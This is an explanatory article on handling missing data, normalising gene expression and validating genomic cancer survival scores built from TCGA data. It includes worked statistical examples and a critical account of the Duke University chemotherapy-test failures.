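A dataset that contains the right patients can still lack some of their measurements. TCGA's standard clinical dataset lacks the race of most prostate cancer patients, the stage of 75 of its 528 head and neck cancer patients, and the grade of all 1,097 breast cancer patients. Molecular data and slide images can also be missing. *A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities* (Zanitti, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) used TCGA's two main lung cancer cohorts, where about 15% of patients lacked methylation data, 8% lacked RNA data and 3% lacked slide images.

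Some missing values can be filled in without statistical estimation. Brazel and colleagues found race recorded for nearly all the prostate cancer patients, which suggests that most of the missing race values exist in another version of the records. TCGA's curators entered grade 4 for all 596 glioblastoma patients because glioblastoma is grade 4 by definition. For the head and neck patients, a statistical method can estimate the missing stages from the relationship between stage and the other variables in the 453 patients whose stage is known.

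TCGA's breast cancer file doesn't include tumour grade, so a clinical baseline fitted to it can't include grade either. Many breast cancer scores largely measure how fast tumour cells divide, which pathologists already assess when they assign a grade. A score that improves on age and stage in TCGA may therefore add nothing once grade is known. To check, developers would need another dataset that records grade, or a pathologist to grade the tumours from TCGA's slide images.

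### Why values are missing

The right method depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | A freezer fails and destroys some tumour samples |
| Missing at random | Only values that the dataset records | Doctors order fewer staging scans for older patients, and the dataset records age |
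| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, or something else that nobody recorded | Doctors skip the full set of scans when a cancer has obviously spread, so the gaps are mostly in stage IV |

Comparing patients with and without a value can rule out that the data are missing completely at random. It cannot distinguish data missing at random from data missing not at random, because that would require the missing values themselves.

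Whether a value is missing can also depend on the outcome. For example, patients who die soon after diagnosis may never have their tumour tested. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, point out that such values are missing at random for the developer, who knows which patients died, but missing not at random for a doctor, who doesn't yet know a new patient's outcome.

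### Dropping patients with gaps

The simplest approach is complete-case analysis, which drops every patient with a missing value. Jennings and colleagues found it to be common. It can exclude most patients even when each variable has few missing values. If each of 20 variables is missing independently in 5% of patients, only 36% have a complete record.

Dropping patients can also bias the model. Suppose a cohort has 100 patients with early-stage cancer, of whom 20 die within three years, and 100 with late-stage cancer, of whom 60 die. The model uses stage and a tumour test, and researchers drop everyone without a test result.

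| Who lacks a test result | Early-stage risk | Late-stage risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| A random half of the patients | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 20 early-stage and 60 late-stage patients, regardless of outcome | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Half of those who died | 11% | 43% | 25% |

In the third row only the stage mix has changed, so a model that includes stage would still be correct. In the last row the risks are wrong in both stages, and including stage doesn't help.

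Tsvetanova and colleagues found the same pattern in 600 simulated scenarios with two predictors, one of them partly missing. Models developed on complete cases performed nearly as well as the true model when missingness depended only on the predictors, but not when it depended on the outcome. Testing on complete cases was less reliable, giving slightly biased performance estimates even when missingness depended only on the fully recorded predictor, as expected if dropping patients changes the case mix.

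Yang, Khera and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database*, checked 63 variables in a large US hospital registry's records of 1.2 million patients with non-small cell lung cancer. They found that 71% of the patients were missing data for at least one variable. Two-year survival was 33.2% among these patients and 51.6% among those with complete records. Two-year survival for all patients was therefore about 38.5%, so analyzing only complete cases would overstate survival by 13 percentage points.

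Stage explains part of the gap, since patients with incomplete records more often had metastases. But even among patients without metastases, survival was 51.5% with incomplete records and 63.2% with complete ones. In breast cancer the overall difference was only 0.7 percentage points, so the size of the bias in one cancer cannot be assumed to hold in another.

Complete-case analysis is defensible for developing a model if few patients have missing data, missingness does not depend on the outcome given the model's variables, and doctors will measure every variable before using it.

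### Filling in one value or several

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The crudest method fills in the average of the known values without using the patient's other variables. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from those variables. For example, a developer might predict tumour size from age, stage and lymph node status, and publish that regression with the model so that a doctor's software can apply it to new patients.

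Both methods treat the estimate as if someone had measured it. Multiple imputation instead draws each missing value at random from the values that are plausible for that patient, and repeats the process to create several complete datasets. Researchers fit the model in each dataset and combine the results with Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin. The combined coefficient is the average of the separate ones. Its variance is

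T = W + (1 + 1/m) · B

where m is the number of datasets, W is the average of the squared standard errors, and B is the variance of the coefficients between datasets.

Suppose five imputed datasets give log hazard ratios of 0.40, 0.65, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60 for a gene, each with a standard error of 0.20. The average is 0.58, a hazard ratio of 1.79. The within-imputation variance W is 0.20² = 0.040. The squared differences from the average sum to 0.073, and dividing by four gives the between-imputation variance B = 0.018. The total variance T is 0.040 + 1.2 × 0.018 = 0.062, so the standard error is 0.25. Using only one of the datasets would have given a standard error of 0.20, which understates the uncertainty. About 35% of the total variance comes from not knowing the missing values.

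The wider standard error from multiple imputation matters for a claim that the gene is associated with survival, but a risk score uses only the averaged coefficients. For prediction, the main advantage of multiple imputation is stability. The step-by-step guide *Developing clinical prediction models* describes it as the usual recommendation for model development, and single regression imputation as a simpler alternative that can perform well. Both methods assume that values are missing at random.

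Imputation does not restore all the information lost to missing data. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated models with ten predictors and 897 patients, the minimum that a standard formula gives for complete data. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With complete data, the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1 in 53% of simulated datasets. When 40% to 60% of patients had missing data, this share was below 40%. With 60% of patients affected, models using multiple imputation needed twice as many patients to match the results from complete data.

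As a rough guide, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the required sample size by the share of patients with complete records. TCGA's cohorts cannot grow, so developers who have too few patients have to use fewer candidate variables.

### Using the outcome to impute

It seems like cheating to use a patient's survival to fill in a predictor of survival. Whether it causes harm depends on the kind of imputation. Suppose that a gene and a continuous outcome each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that the true slope between them is 0.3, and that the gene value is missing completely at random in half of the patients. With no other variables to help, there are four ways to fill the gaps, and they lead to different slopes:

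| Imputed value | Outcome left out | Outcome used |
|---|---|---|
| Single best prediction | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Random draw | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If the outcome is left out, the best prediction for every missing value is the mean, which leaves the slope unchanged. A prediction that uses the outcome places these patients exactly on a line, so the gene seems to predict an outcome that was used to calculate its values. A random draw that ignores the outcome halves the slope because the drawn values are unrelated to the outcome. A random draw that uses the outcome reproduces both the relationship and the scatter around it.

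*The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (2023) proves that, in general, an imputation model should include the outcome when drawing values at random and leave it out when predicting a single value. The developers of QRISK, a model for cardiovascular disease, initially drew random values without the outcome, and readers pointed out the mistake. In survival analysis, the outcome is both whether the patient died and how long the patient was followed.

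Developers can legitimately use the outcome to impute missing predictors, because they already know it and want to learn how it relates to the predictors. A new patient's outcome is unknown, so the doctor's software can't use the same imputation model. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) simulated this situation in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*. When new patients could have missing values, models were better calibrated if developers had left the outcome out of multiple imputation throughout than if they had used it. Leaving it out biased the coefficients, but it kept imputation consistent between development and use, which mattered more for calibration in that setting.

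The choice therefore depends on what will happen when a new patient has a gap. The table follows the simulations by Tsvetanova and colleagues.

| Plan for a new patient | Development data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor must measure every variable first | Multiple imputation with the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| The software fills in the average | The same averages | The same averages |
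| The software predicts the missing value | Regression imputation without the outcome | The same regression |
| The software switches to a model without that variable | A separate model for each pattern of gaps | The same set of models |

Only the first row uses the outcome to fill in missing test data. This is acceptable there because the aim is to estimate how the model would perform if nothing were missing. The same approach would give a misleading estimate of performance in a clinic where values are missing.

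When the chance that a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome, every method tested in the simulations produced models that were poorly calibrated on complete data. Developers who suspect this pattern can shift the imputed values up or down by a plausible amount and check how much the predictions change, but collecting the missing data is better.

### Imputing inside each training fold

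Testing a model within TCGA requires keeping some patients out of the fitting process, including imputation. If researchers impute the whole dataset before splitting it, the test patients influence the values used in training and can no longer substitute for separately collected data.

Imputation does the most damage when it uses the outcome. In the example above, the best single prediction of a missing gene value from the outcome is 0.3 times the patient's outcome. Among test patients with imputed values, the gene would then rank the outcomes perfectly, however weak its real effect.

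Researchers should split the patients into training and test sets first, then fit the imputation model on the training patients only. They then fit the prediction model, including any gene selection, and apply both models unchanged to the test patients. In cross-validation, they repeat all of these steps in every fold. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, argue that bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples patients to estimate optimism, likewise requires a separate imputation for each resampled dataset.

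Mi and colleagues tested resampling followed by regression imputation on simulated survival data modelled on 3,532 breast cancer patients. It gave less biased estimates of performance than complete-case analysis, even when a single variable was missing in 5% of patients. With 750 patients and six variables missing in 15% to 60% of them, 57.7% of the simulated datasets had too few complete cases to fit the model. All missing values were simulated as missing at random, which favours imputation.

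### Treating the gap as information

A missing-indicator model adds a variable that is 1 if a value is missing and 0 otherwise, and replaces the missing value with a constant such as the mean. The model can then account for a difference in risk between patients with and without missing values, like the one in the US registry.

Indicators that mark which values are missing can work well. In hospital data on bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that indicators gave better discrimination and calibration than several kinds of imputation. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) describes a comparison on large health databases in which no method was significantly better than filling in the mean and adding an indicator.

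The gain lasts only while the reasons for the missing data stay the same. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a cholesterol test that doctors order selectively. If a model runs unseen inside the hospital's software, doctors may keep ordering the test as before. If they receive a score chart that lists cholesterol, they are likely to order it for more patients, and a missing result will no longer indicate the same thing about a patient.

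Missing-data indicators are hard to justify in TCGA. Many gaps reflect which forms a contributing hospital completed, so an indicator may identify the hospital, and that paperwork does not affect a future patient's risk. Sisk and colleagues also found that indicators could harm a model if the gaps depended on the outcome and new patients had complete data. Indicators are defensible when the development data come from the same clinics and record system where doctors will use the model.

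### Models built for missing data types

A patient whose tumour was not sequenced lacks about 20,000 gene values at once. Machine-learning researchers have designed networks that accept patients with some types of data, or modalities, missing, such as RNA or slide images.

Modality dropout hides whole data types at random during training, so that the network learns to predict from the rest. Latent reconstruction compresses each data type into a short list of numbers, its latent representation, and then estimates a missing representation from the available ones or from similar patients. Zanitti and colleagues combined dropout with a related method, in which the network averages the available representations using learned weights and is penalised during training if it cannot reproduce the patient's available data types from that average.

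Reconstruction cannot add information about a new patient. If only slides are available, the network calculates the reconstructed RNA from the slides, so its prediction still depends on the slides alone. Any benefit comes from training on patients with different data types. The natural comparison is therefore a plain model trained only on the data types available for the patient. With four data types, this could require 15 separate models, one for each combination, and some would have very few deaths to learn from. A single flexible network is practical because it avoids training all of these models.

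*MUST* (2026) reports a C-index of 0.742 in five TCGA cancers with both slides and genomic data, 0.739 without the slides and 0.716 without the genomic data. Losing the genomic data lowers the C-index more and is also more likely in practice. According to *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* (2025), hospitals keep slides for most cancer patients but often have no matching RNA data. The paper adds that existing methods usually need patients with paired data for training and transfer poorly when a whole data type is absent at prediction.

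Zanitti and colleagues tested their network by hiding 10% to 90% of the RNA, methylation and slide data, but never the clinical variables. In lung adenocarcinoma, its C-index stayed between about 0.64 and 0.67. This is weak evidence that the network is robust to missing data, because the hidden data were adding nothing to its performance. A version that used only clinical variables reached 0.669, against 0.651 with all four data types. In squamous lung cancer, the other cohort, the full model did slightly better than clinical variables alone (0.575 against 0.557), but the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

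A more informative design varies the gaps in training and at prediction separately. *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* (2026) trains models on four TCGA cancers with a total missing rate of 60%, split between slides and genomic data in five ways, and tests each on slides alone, genomic data alone and both. It still removes data at random, so the data are missing completely at random, whereas real patients without sequencing may be older, sicker or treated at smaller hospitals. Networks that handle missing modalities are defensible if they outperform a plain model that uses only the always-available data in the same patients, preferably including some whose data are really missing.

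### Genes that another platform does not measure

When researchers test a score on an older dataset, some of the score's genes may be missing for every patient because the laboratory's equipment didn't measure them. The mechanisms above are little help because, although the genes are missing for reasons unrelated to individual patients, the dataset contains no values from which to learn how they relate to the other genes.

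Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NFE2L2-Associated Ferroptosis Resistance Reshapes the Tumor Immune Microenvironment*, built a 16-gene score for prostate cancer from genes involved in ferroptosis, an iron-dependent form of cell death. It predicts biochemical recurrence, a rise in the blood marker PSA after surgery. They tested it in two public cohorts, applying the same formula to whichever of the 16 genes were available.

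| Cohort | Patients | Genes available | C-index | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA (development) | 443 | 16 of 16 | 0.76 | – |
| First external cohort | 248 | 11 of 16 | 0.587 | 1.55 (1.10 to 2.20) |
| Second external cohort | 94 | 16 of 16 | 0.658 | 5.80 (2.55 to 13.16) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the score generalises across platforms. However, the first external cohort lacked data on five of the 16 genes, so they could only test a score using the other 11, with the weights chosen for the full score. The result is evidence that this 11-gene score is weakly associated with recurrence, but it does not test the 16-gene score. It also does not show how much the missing genes matter, because the cohorts differ in their patients and equipment, and the C-index fell in the second cohort too, where all 16 genes were available.

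Leaving a gene out of the formula is the same as setting its value to zero. If the developers scaled every gene to a mean of zero, this fills in the average. Otherwise, it can shift every patient's score substantially. A gene with a coefficient of 0.26 and an average log expression of 10 contributes 2.6 to a typical score, so omitting it divides the predicted hazard by about 13. The ranking may barely change, in which case a researcher who splits the new cohort at its own median won't notice the error. Absolute risk estimates and classifications based on a fixed cut-off would still be badly wrong.

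Developers can avoid the problem by restricting the candidate genes, before fitting, to those that all the intended platforms measure. If it is too late for that, they can compute the 11-gene score in TCGA as well. Any fall in the C-index there is due to losing the five genes, not to a change of patients or equipment. They can also refit an 11-gene model in TCGA, lock it, and report it as a new model.

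Another option is to predict each missing gene from the measured ones, using regressions fitted in TCGA. In a linear score, this is equivalent to reweighting the 11 remaining genes. It assumes that genes vary together on the new equipment as they do in TCGA. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for studies that combine several hospitals or datasets, asks researchers to assess whether to impute variables that are missing for everyone in one dataset, and to report how they decided.

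## Measuring gene expression so that a single new patient can be scored

Gene expression values in a new dataset can be on a different scale from TCGA's, even if the dataset includes every gene in the score. TCGA's laboratories sequenced RNA from frozen tumours, whereas most hospitals keep tumour tissue in formalin-fixed blocks and may use other equipment. Researchers also usually adjust the measurements of a whole cohort together, but a clinic needs a result for one patient at a time.

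### Why the same tumour gives different values

RNA sequencing breaks messenger RNA into fragments, reads them and counts how many come from each gene. The count rises with the gene's activity, but also with its length and with the total number of fragments read. A microarray measures the glow of labelled copies of the RNA that stick to short DNA probes on a slide. Some probes bind better than others, so two equally active genes can give different signals. Quantitative PCR copies one gene's sequence repeatedly and records how many rounds of copying are needed to reach a set signal. A more active gene needs fewer rounds, so a lower raw value means higher activity, unlike in the other two methods.

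Formalin preserves the structure of the tissue but breaks RNA into short pieces and alters it chemically, and it affects the RNA of some genes more than others.

Even the same method gives different values in different laboratories or on different days. TCGA data also have these batch effects. *Classification of non-TCGA cancer samples to TCGA molecular subtypes* (Ellrott, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used TCGA expression data that curators had corrected for the type of sequencing machine, the sequencing centre and, in prostate cancer, the plate that held the samples. The curators removed the values for about 10% of genes in the adjusted samples because these genes had mostly zero counts or still showed batch effects. Most of the glioblastoma data came from older microarrays.

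If a batch adds an amount d to the log expression of each gene, a different d for each, every patient's risk score in that batch changes by

β1d1 + β2d2 + …

If a model uses three genes with coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, and a batch effect shifts their measured expression by +0.6, −0.2 and −0.5, every score in that batch rises by 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.44. This multiplies every predicted hazard by e^0.44 ≈ 1.55. The ranking within the batch stays the same, but the absolute risks are too high and a fixed cut-off puts too many patients in the high-risk group.

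### Normalising within one sample

The simplest corrections use only the patient's own sample. A common one for RNA sequencing is transcripts per million (TPM). The laboratory divides each gene's read count by the gene's length, divides the result by the sum of these values over all genes, and multiplies by a million. Suppose a laboratory sequences a tumour twice, the second time at double the depth. A gene 2,000 bases long gets 400 reads the first time and 800 the second, or 200 and 400 per thousand bases. If the sums over all genes are 10 million and 20 million, the gene's TPM is 20 both times.

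PCR tests use housekeeping genes, whose activity varies little between tumours, for the same purpose. The laboratory subtracts their average value from the value of each gene in the score.

Within-sample methods work for a single patient, but they can't correct a shift that affects one gene and not another, such as one caused by a weak microarray probe. TPM has a further limitation because it measures each gene's share of a total. If a few previously silent genes become active enough to make up 20% of the total, the TPM of every other gene falls by a fifth even though its activity has not changed.

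Quantile normalisation ranks the genes in a sample by expression and replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a reference distribution. The reference is usually the average of the samples processed together, so a patient's values depend on the other patients unless researchers store one reference and use it every time.

### Standardising each gene within a cohort

Researchers often remove gene-specific shifts by subtracting each gene's cohort mean from its values and dividing by its cohort standard deviation. Every gene then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every cohort, whatever the equipment. *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine* (Leek, 2015) describes normalising across samples as the usual practice both when building a signature and when applying it.

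The procedure also removes real differences between groups of patients. Consider a breast cancer score with two genes:

score = 0.6 × MKI67 − 0.4 × ESR1

MKI67 is active in dividing cells, and ESR1 makes the oestrogen receptor. One patient has log expression values of 7.0 for MKI67 and 10.0 for ESR1. The table shows these values standardised against three sets of patients, with the five-year risk calculated from each score using a baseline survival of 80%. All figures are illustrative.

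| Patients used for standardising | MKI67 mean (SD) | ESR1 mean (SD) | Patient's standardised values | Score | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development cohort | 6.5 (1.0) | 9.0 (2.0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Clinic with mostly slow-growing, receptor-positive tumours | 6.0 (0.8) | 11.0 (1.0) | 1.25 and −1.0 | 1.15 | 51% |
| Clinic with mostly fast-growing, receptor-negative tumours | 8.0 (0.8) | 7.0 (1.5) | −1.25 and 2.0 | −1.55 | 5% |

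The patient's tumour and measurements are the same in all three rows, but the estimated risk varies from 5% to 51% because the score compares the patient with the rest of the cohort. If the laboratory tests the patient alone, each gene's mean equals the patient's own value and its standard deviation is zero, so the score cannot be calculated. If the laboratory only subtracts the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, every patient tested alone scores zero.

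An external test that standardises expression using the new cohort's own means and standard deviations can show that a score ranks those patients well, but not that a clinic could use the score.

### Batch correction

ComBat, a widely used method of batch correction, adjusts the mean and the variance of each gene in each batch. *Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays* gives its first step as

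Z = (Y − α − Xβ) / σ

where Y is a gene's expression in one sample, α is the gene's overall average and σ its standard deviation. Xβ is the part of the expression that known variables such as stage explain, which researchers want to keep. ComBat then assumes that the Z values within a batch follow a normal distribution with mean γ and variance δ². It subtracts γ, divides by δ, and reverses the first step to return the values to the original scale.

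A small batch gives poor estimates of γ and δ for any single gene. According to *Batch correction of microarray data substantially improves the identification of genes*, ComBat handles small batches well because it also uses information from the other genes. Suppose one gene appears to read 1.0 too high in a batch of ten samples, while the other genes read 0.3 too high on average. ComBat's estimate for that gene falls between 0.3 and 1.0.

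The method fails when batches differ in their patients. If one laboratory handled only late-stage tumours and another only early-stage ones, no calculation can separate the effect of stage from the effect of the laboratory. Researchers sometimes include the outcome among the variables whose effects the correction should preserve, but this leaks information about the test patients' outcomes into their corrected gene values. Splitting the data by hospital does not prevent this if the researchers correct the whole dataset first.

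Standard ComBat changes every batch, including the one used to fit the model, so adding new patients alters the development data. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* proposes a version that leaves one reference batch unchanged and adjusts the others to match it. In a simulation, researchers measured how many genes an analysis correctly classified as belonging or not belonging to a signature.

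| Adjustment | First batch alone | Both batches combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 58.5% |
| Standard ComBat | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference-batch ComBat | 100% | 91% |

With TCGA as the reference, researchers could adjust each new cohort while keeping the model locked. A clinic still couldn't score a single new patient this way, because estimating a batch's mean and variance takes several patients. The method also assumes that the new patients resemble the TCGA patients apart from the variables in X.

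### Does normalisation help a model transfer?

In *Associations of Normalization and Regularization with Machine Learning Overfitting in Cross-dataset Classification*, Deng and Zhang paired three TCGA cohorts with outside ones: lung adenocarcinoma with a cohort from Singapore, melanoma with 40 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, and glioblastoma with 97 patients from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium. They trained six kinds of model to classify patients as dead or alive at last contact and compared six ways of preparing the expression data. The table gives the best AUC for each cancer, which is the equivalent of the C-index for a yes-or-no outcome.

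| Cancer | Best AUC, held-out patients from the same dataset | Best AUC, outside cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.889 | 0.690 |
| Melanoma | 0.807 | 0.706 |
| Glioblastoma | 0.887 | 0.787 |

Compared with using all genes without preparation, the preparation methods raised the median AUC by 0.12 to 0.28 within a dataset, but changed it by −0.03 to +0.08 in the outside cohorts. Deng and Zhang conclude that normalisation increases overfitting and recommend using it cautiously.

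Performance clearly dropped, but normalisation may not be the cause. One of the six methods only selected genes associated with death, without changing their values, and it raised the median AUC within a dataset by 0.15 to 0.28, about as much as the others. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably comes from gene selection. The data had also been standardised before the comparison began, and Deng and Zhang applied each method separately to the training and test sets. The study thus compares cohort-level methods and does not show how a model with stored normalisation values would have performed.

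Even the figures from outside data are probably too high, because Deng and Zhang tried many gene-selection thresholds for each method and reported the best result on those data, as they did for their own. Classifying patients as dead or alive also ignores censoring.

Deng and Zhang favour LASSO, the penalised regression method that produces most short gene lists. With gene selection alone, it had the highest AUC on outside data of the six models in lung cancer (0.680) and glioblastoma (0.787), and the second highest in melanoma (0.664). But its balanced accuracy in lung cancer (the average of the shares of dead and living patients it classified correctly) was only 0.553, where 0.5 is chance. Either a shift in scores between the cohorts or the small share of patients who had died would produce this pattern.

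### Ways to score one patient

The most direct remedy is to store the development cohort's means and standard deviations with the coefficients, as Yasar and colleagues did for their glioma score. The breast cancer patient above then scores 0.10 regardless of which other patients the clinic tests. This works only if the clinic's measurements are on the same scale as the development data. If its equipment measures ESR1 1.5 units too low, the standardised value falls by 0.75 and the score rises by 0.30.

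Reference samples can correct such a shift. The laboratory measures the same reference RNA in every run and compares the result with its known value. If ESR1 in the reference should be 10.7 but measures 9.2, the laboratory adds 1.5 to the patient's value. The reference has to behave like the patient's sample. Intact RNA from cultured cells may not do so if the patient's RNA comes from formalin-fixed tissue. Developers can also link a new assay to the scale of the development data by measuring a set of tumours with both the new assay and the original method.

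Another remedy is to use only the order of the genes' expression values within a sample. A gene-pair score might add a point for each pair in which the first gene is more active than the second. In the patient above, MKI67 (7.0) is below ESR1 (10.0). That order doesn't depend on other patients' data, and it stays the same if the same amount is added to all of the sample's values. Marchionni, Afsari and colleagues (2013) applied this approach to breast cancer prognosis in *A simple and reproducible breast cancer prognostic test*.

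A pair records only which gene is higher, so it loses the size of the difference. Gene-specific shifts can still reverse the order. If a microarray read ESR1 3.5 units too low, the patient's value would be 6.5, below MKI67. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing pairs with large gaps and checking that the order holds on each platform.

The fourth option is to build a targeted assay, which measures only the genes in the score, using PCR or short probes that work on degraded RNA. The developers measure tumours with known outcomes on the new assay, refit the coefficients and lock the model again, so only the choice of genes still comes from TCGA. Because the coefficients have changed, the developers need to validate the new model in other patients. Prosigna, a commercial breast cancer test, was developed in a similar way. Its developers moved a 50-gene classifier from PCR to a platform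 that counts probes, then checked the new version on separate formalin-fixed tumours.

### Assigning new tumours to TCGA subtypes

A targeted assay is practical only if a few genes are enough. Ellrott and colleagues tested this for molecular subtypes, groups of tumours with similar molecular profiles. Researchers usually find subtypes by clustering a whole cohort, which gives no rule for classifying a new patient.

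Ellrott and colleagues trained classifiers with five machine-learning approaches on 8,791 TCGA tumours from 26 cancer cohorts and 106 subtypes. They fitted 412,585 models and released 737 of them as ready-to-run software. For most cohorts, performance levelled off at about ten features. In half of the cohorts, the best model using one type of data did as well as the best model using all five. RNA was the most useful data type for most cancers.

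The breast cancer models were tested on two outside datasets that already had subtype labels. METABRIC supplied 939 frozen tumours measured on microarrays, and AURORA supplied 28 formalin-fixed tumours. The models' predictions agreed closely with the METABRIC labels, and performance in AURORA was similar. The AURORA result is imprecise because it rests on only 28 tumours. For example, if 25 of the 28 labels had matched, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement would run from about 72% to 98%.

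Neither test scored patients one at a time. For each gene, Ellrott and colleagues mapped the distribution of values across the whole outside cohort onto TCGA's. This suited METABRIC because its subtype mix was fairly similar to TCGA's. Luminal A tumours, usually the least aggressive subtype, made up 50% of the tested METABRIC tumours and 54% of TCGA's. In a clinic that treats only receptor-positive patients, the same mapping would give some patients ESR1 values typical of receptor-negative tumours.

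Ellrott and colleagues also tried a classifier based on gene pairs, which is less sensitive to the platform. It performed comparably to the other methods but was never the best. For each released model, they list the lowest prediction score at which 95% of classifications were correct in cross-validation, if such a score exists. They suggest labelling tumours with no strong prediction "unknown", which is sensible for a clinic, but the cut-off needs checking on the clinic's own assay.

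The outside tests covered only one of the 26 cohorts and measured agreement on subtype, not prediction of survival. A correct subtype label helps a patient only if the subtype predicts the outcome or guides treatment.

### What analytical validation measures

Once developers have chosen an assay and locked the model, analytical validation checks whether the assay and model together give a dependable score. This validation should use the kind of tissue that the clinic will send.

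| Property | What the laboratory does | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Tests the same sample several times under the same conditions | Standard deviation of the score |
| Reproducibility | Has several laboratories test material from the same tumours | Average difference and spread between laboratories |
| Failure rate | Tests a consecutive series of ordinary clinical samples | Share with no valid result, and the reasons |
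| Minimum tissue | Dilutes the RNA and mixes in normal tissue | Smallest amount of RNA and tumour that gives a stable score |

Random error is more likely to change a patient's risk group when the patient's score is close to the cut-off. Suppose that repeated tests of a sample have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that the cut-off is 0. A patient with a true score of 0.5 has less than a 1% chance of a result below the cut-off, but a patient with a true score of 0.1 has a 31% chance. Laboratories should therefore report how many patients change risk group on retesting, and the patients retested should include enough with scores near the cut-off.

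Two laboratories' scores can be perfectly correlated and still give different predictions. If one laboratory's log-hazard scores are always 0.4 higher than the other's, its predicted hazards are 49% higher. *Robust interlaboratory reproducibility of a gene expression signature measurement* reports high reproducibility for a 70-gene breast cancer signature, both within and between three laboratories. All three followed the same strictly controlled procedures, so the result is good evidence that a standardised assay is reproducible, but little evidence that scores would stay the same on different equipment.

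Test failures are not random, because small tumours and old tissue blocks yield less RNA. A test that often fails on small tumours is least useful for patients with early-stage cancer. Researchers can't detect this problem in TCGA data because the project accepted only samples with enough good-quality tissue.

Normal tissue in a sample causes the same error every time the test is repeated on that sample. If a gene's expression is 100 units in tumour cells and 20 in normal cells, a sample that is half normal tissue measures 60, which lowers the log2 value from 6.6 to 5.9. Developers can set a minimum share of tumour cells and ask a pathologist to check it before testing.

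### The Duke University case

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported gene expression tests that appeared to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. For each drug, they selected genes whose expression differed between the most sensitive and most resistant laboratory-grown cancer cells, then used those genes to fit a model that classified patients' tumours. The tests were meant to predict drug response rather than prognosis and did not use TCGA, but the kinds of failure that followed could affect any genomic score.

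Baggerly and Coombes, two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the work because colleagues wanted to use it. They had to reconstruct the methods from the raw data and published figures, and they found simple errors in one test after another (*Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, 2009).

| Drug | What Baggerly and Coombes found |
|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | Reversed labels for sensitive and resistant cells; only 84 distinct samples among 122 test samples, some labelled both sensitive and resistant |
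| Cisplatin | A gene list shifted by one row, so that it named the wrong genes; two listed probes that were not on the microarray used |
| Pemetrexed | A shifted gene list and reversed labels |
| Cyclophosphamide | A published AUC of 0.943, against 0.348 when recomputed |
| Temozolomide | A published figure identical to the one for cisplatin |

Reversed labels could lead a test to recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. The shifted gene lists would have misled anyone who built a targeted assay from them. The developers cited four genes in the cisplatin list as evidence of biological plausibility, but the software had not selected those genes.

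The Duke data also had the measurement problems described above. The researchers had standardised the doxorubicin training and test data separately. In a study comparing two chemotherapy combinations, laboratories had processed all of one treatment group's samples at a different time and on a different scanner from the other group's, so batch correction could not have separated the effect of the treatment from differences in processing.

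The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) examined how the gene-expression tests had reached patients. Three Duke trials used them to choose chemotherapy and enrolled 127 of a planned 467 people with breast or lung cancer. The committee considered it a serious flaw that the researchers had not locked the models before evaluating them. For example, they had used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours. They had also tested the cisplatin model on ovarian cancer cells and tumours but used it in a lung cancer trial.

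Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) raised concerns, and asked two outside statisticians to review the tests. During the review, Baggerly reported to Duke that all the samples in a newly posted validation dataset were mislabelled. The university's leaders did not pass his report on to the reviewers, fearing that it would bias them. The reviewers judged the approach viable, although they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results. The trials resumed in early 2010.

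NCI then obtained the data and code for the cisplatin test but could not reproduce its results. In October 2010 Duke told NCI that several validation datasets were corrupted. The recorded drug sensitivities of the ovarian cancer cells differed from the original measurements, and the test's association with sensitivity disappeared when a Duke statistician used the correct values. Duke, which had suspended the trials again that July, closed two of them in November and the third in February 2011.

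NCI had been more cautious with another test from the same group, a prognostic score for lung cancer. Worried that laboratory batch effects might distort the score, it insisted that a trial measure the score without using it to choose treatment. When NCI later obtained the data and code, its reviewers found the model unstable and could not reproduce the results submitted to support the trial.

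## Estimating performance within TCGA

Most developers estimate within TCGA how well their model will rank new patients by risk, because outside cohorts with the necessary gene measurements and outcomes are scarce. These estimates can be badly wrong, and the errors nearly always overstate performance.

### Why a model looks better on its own patients

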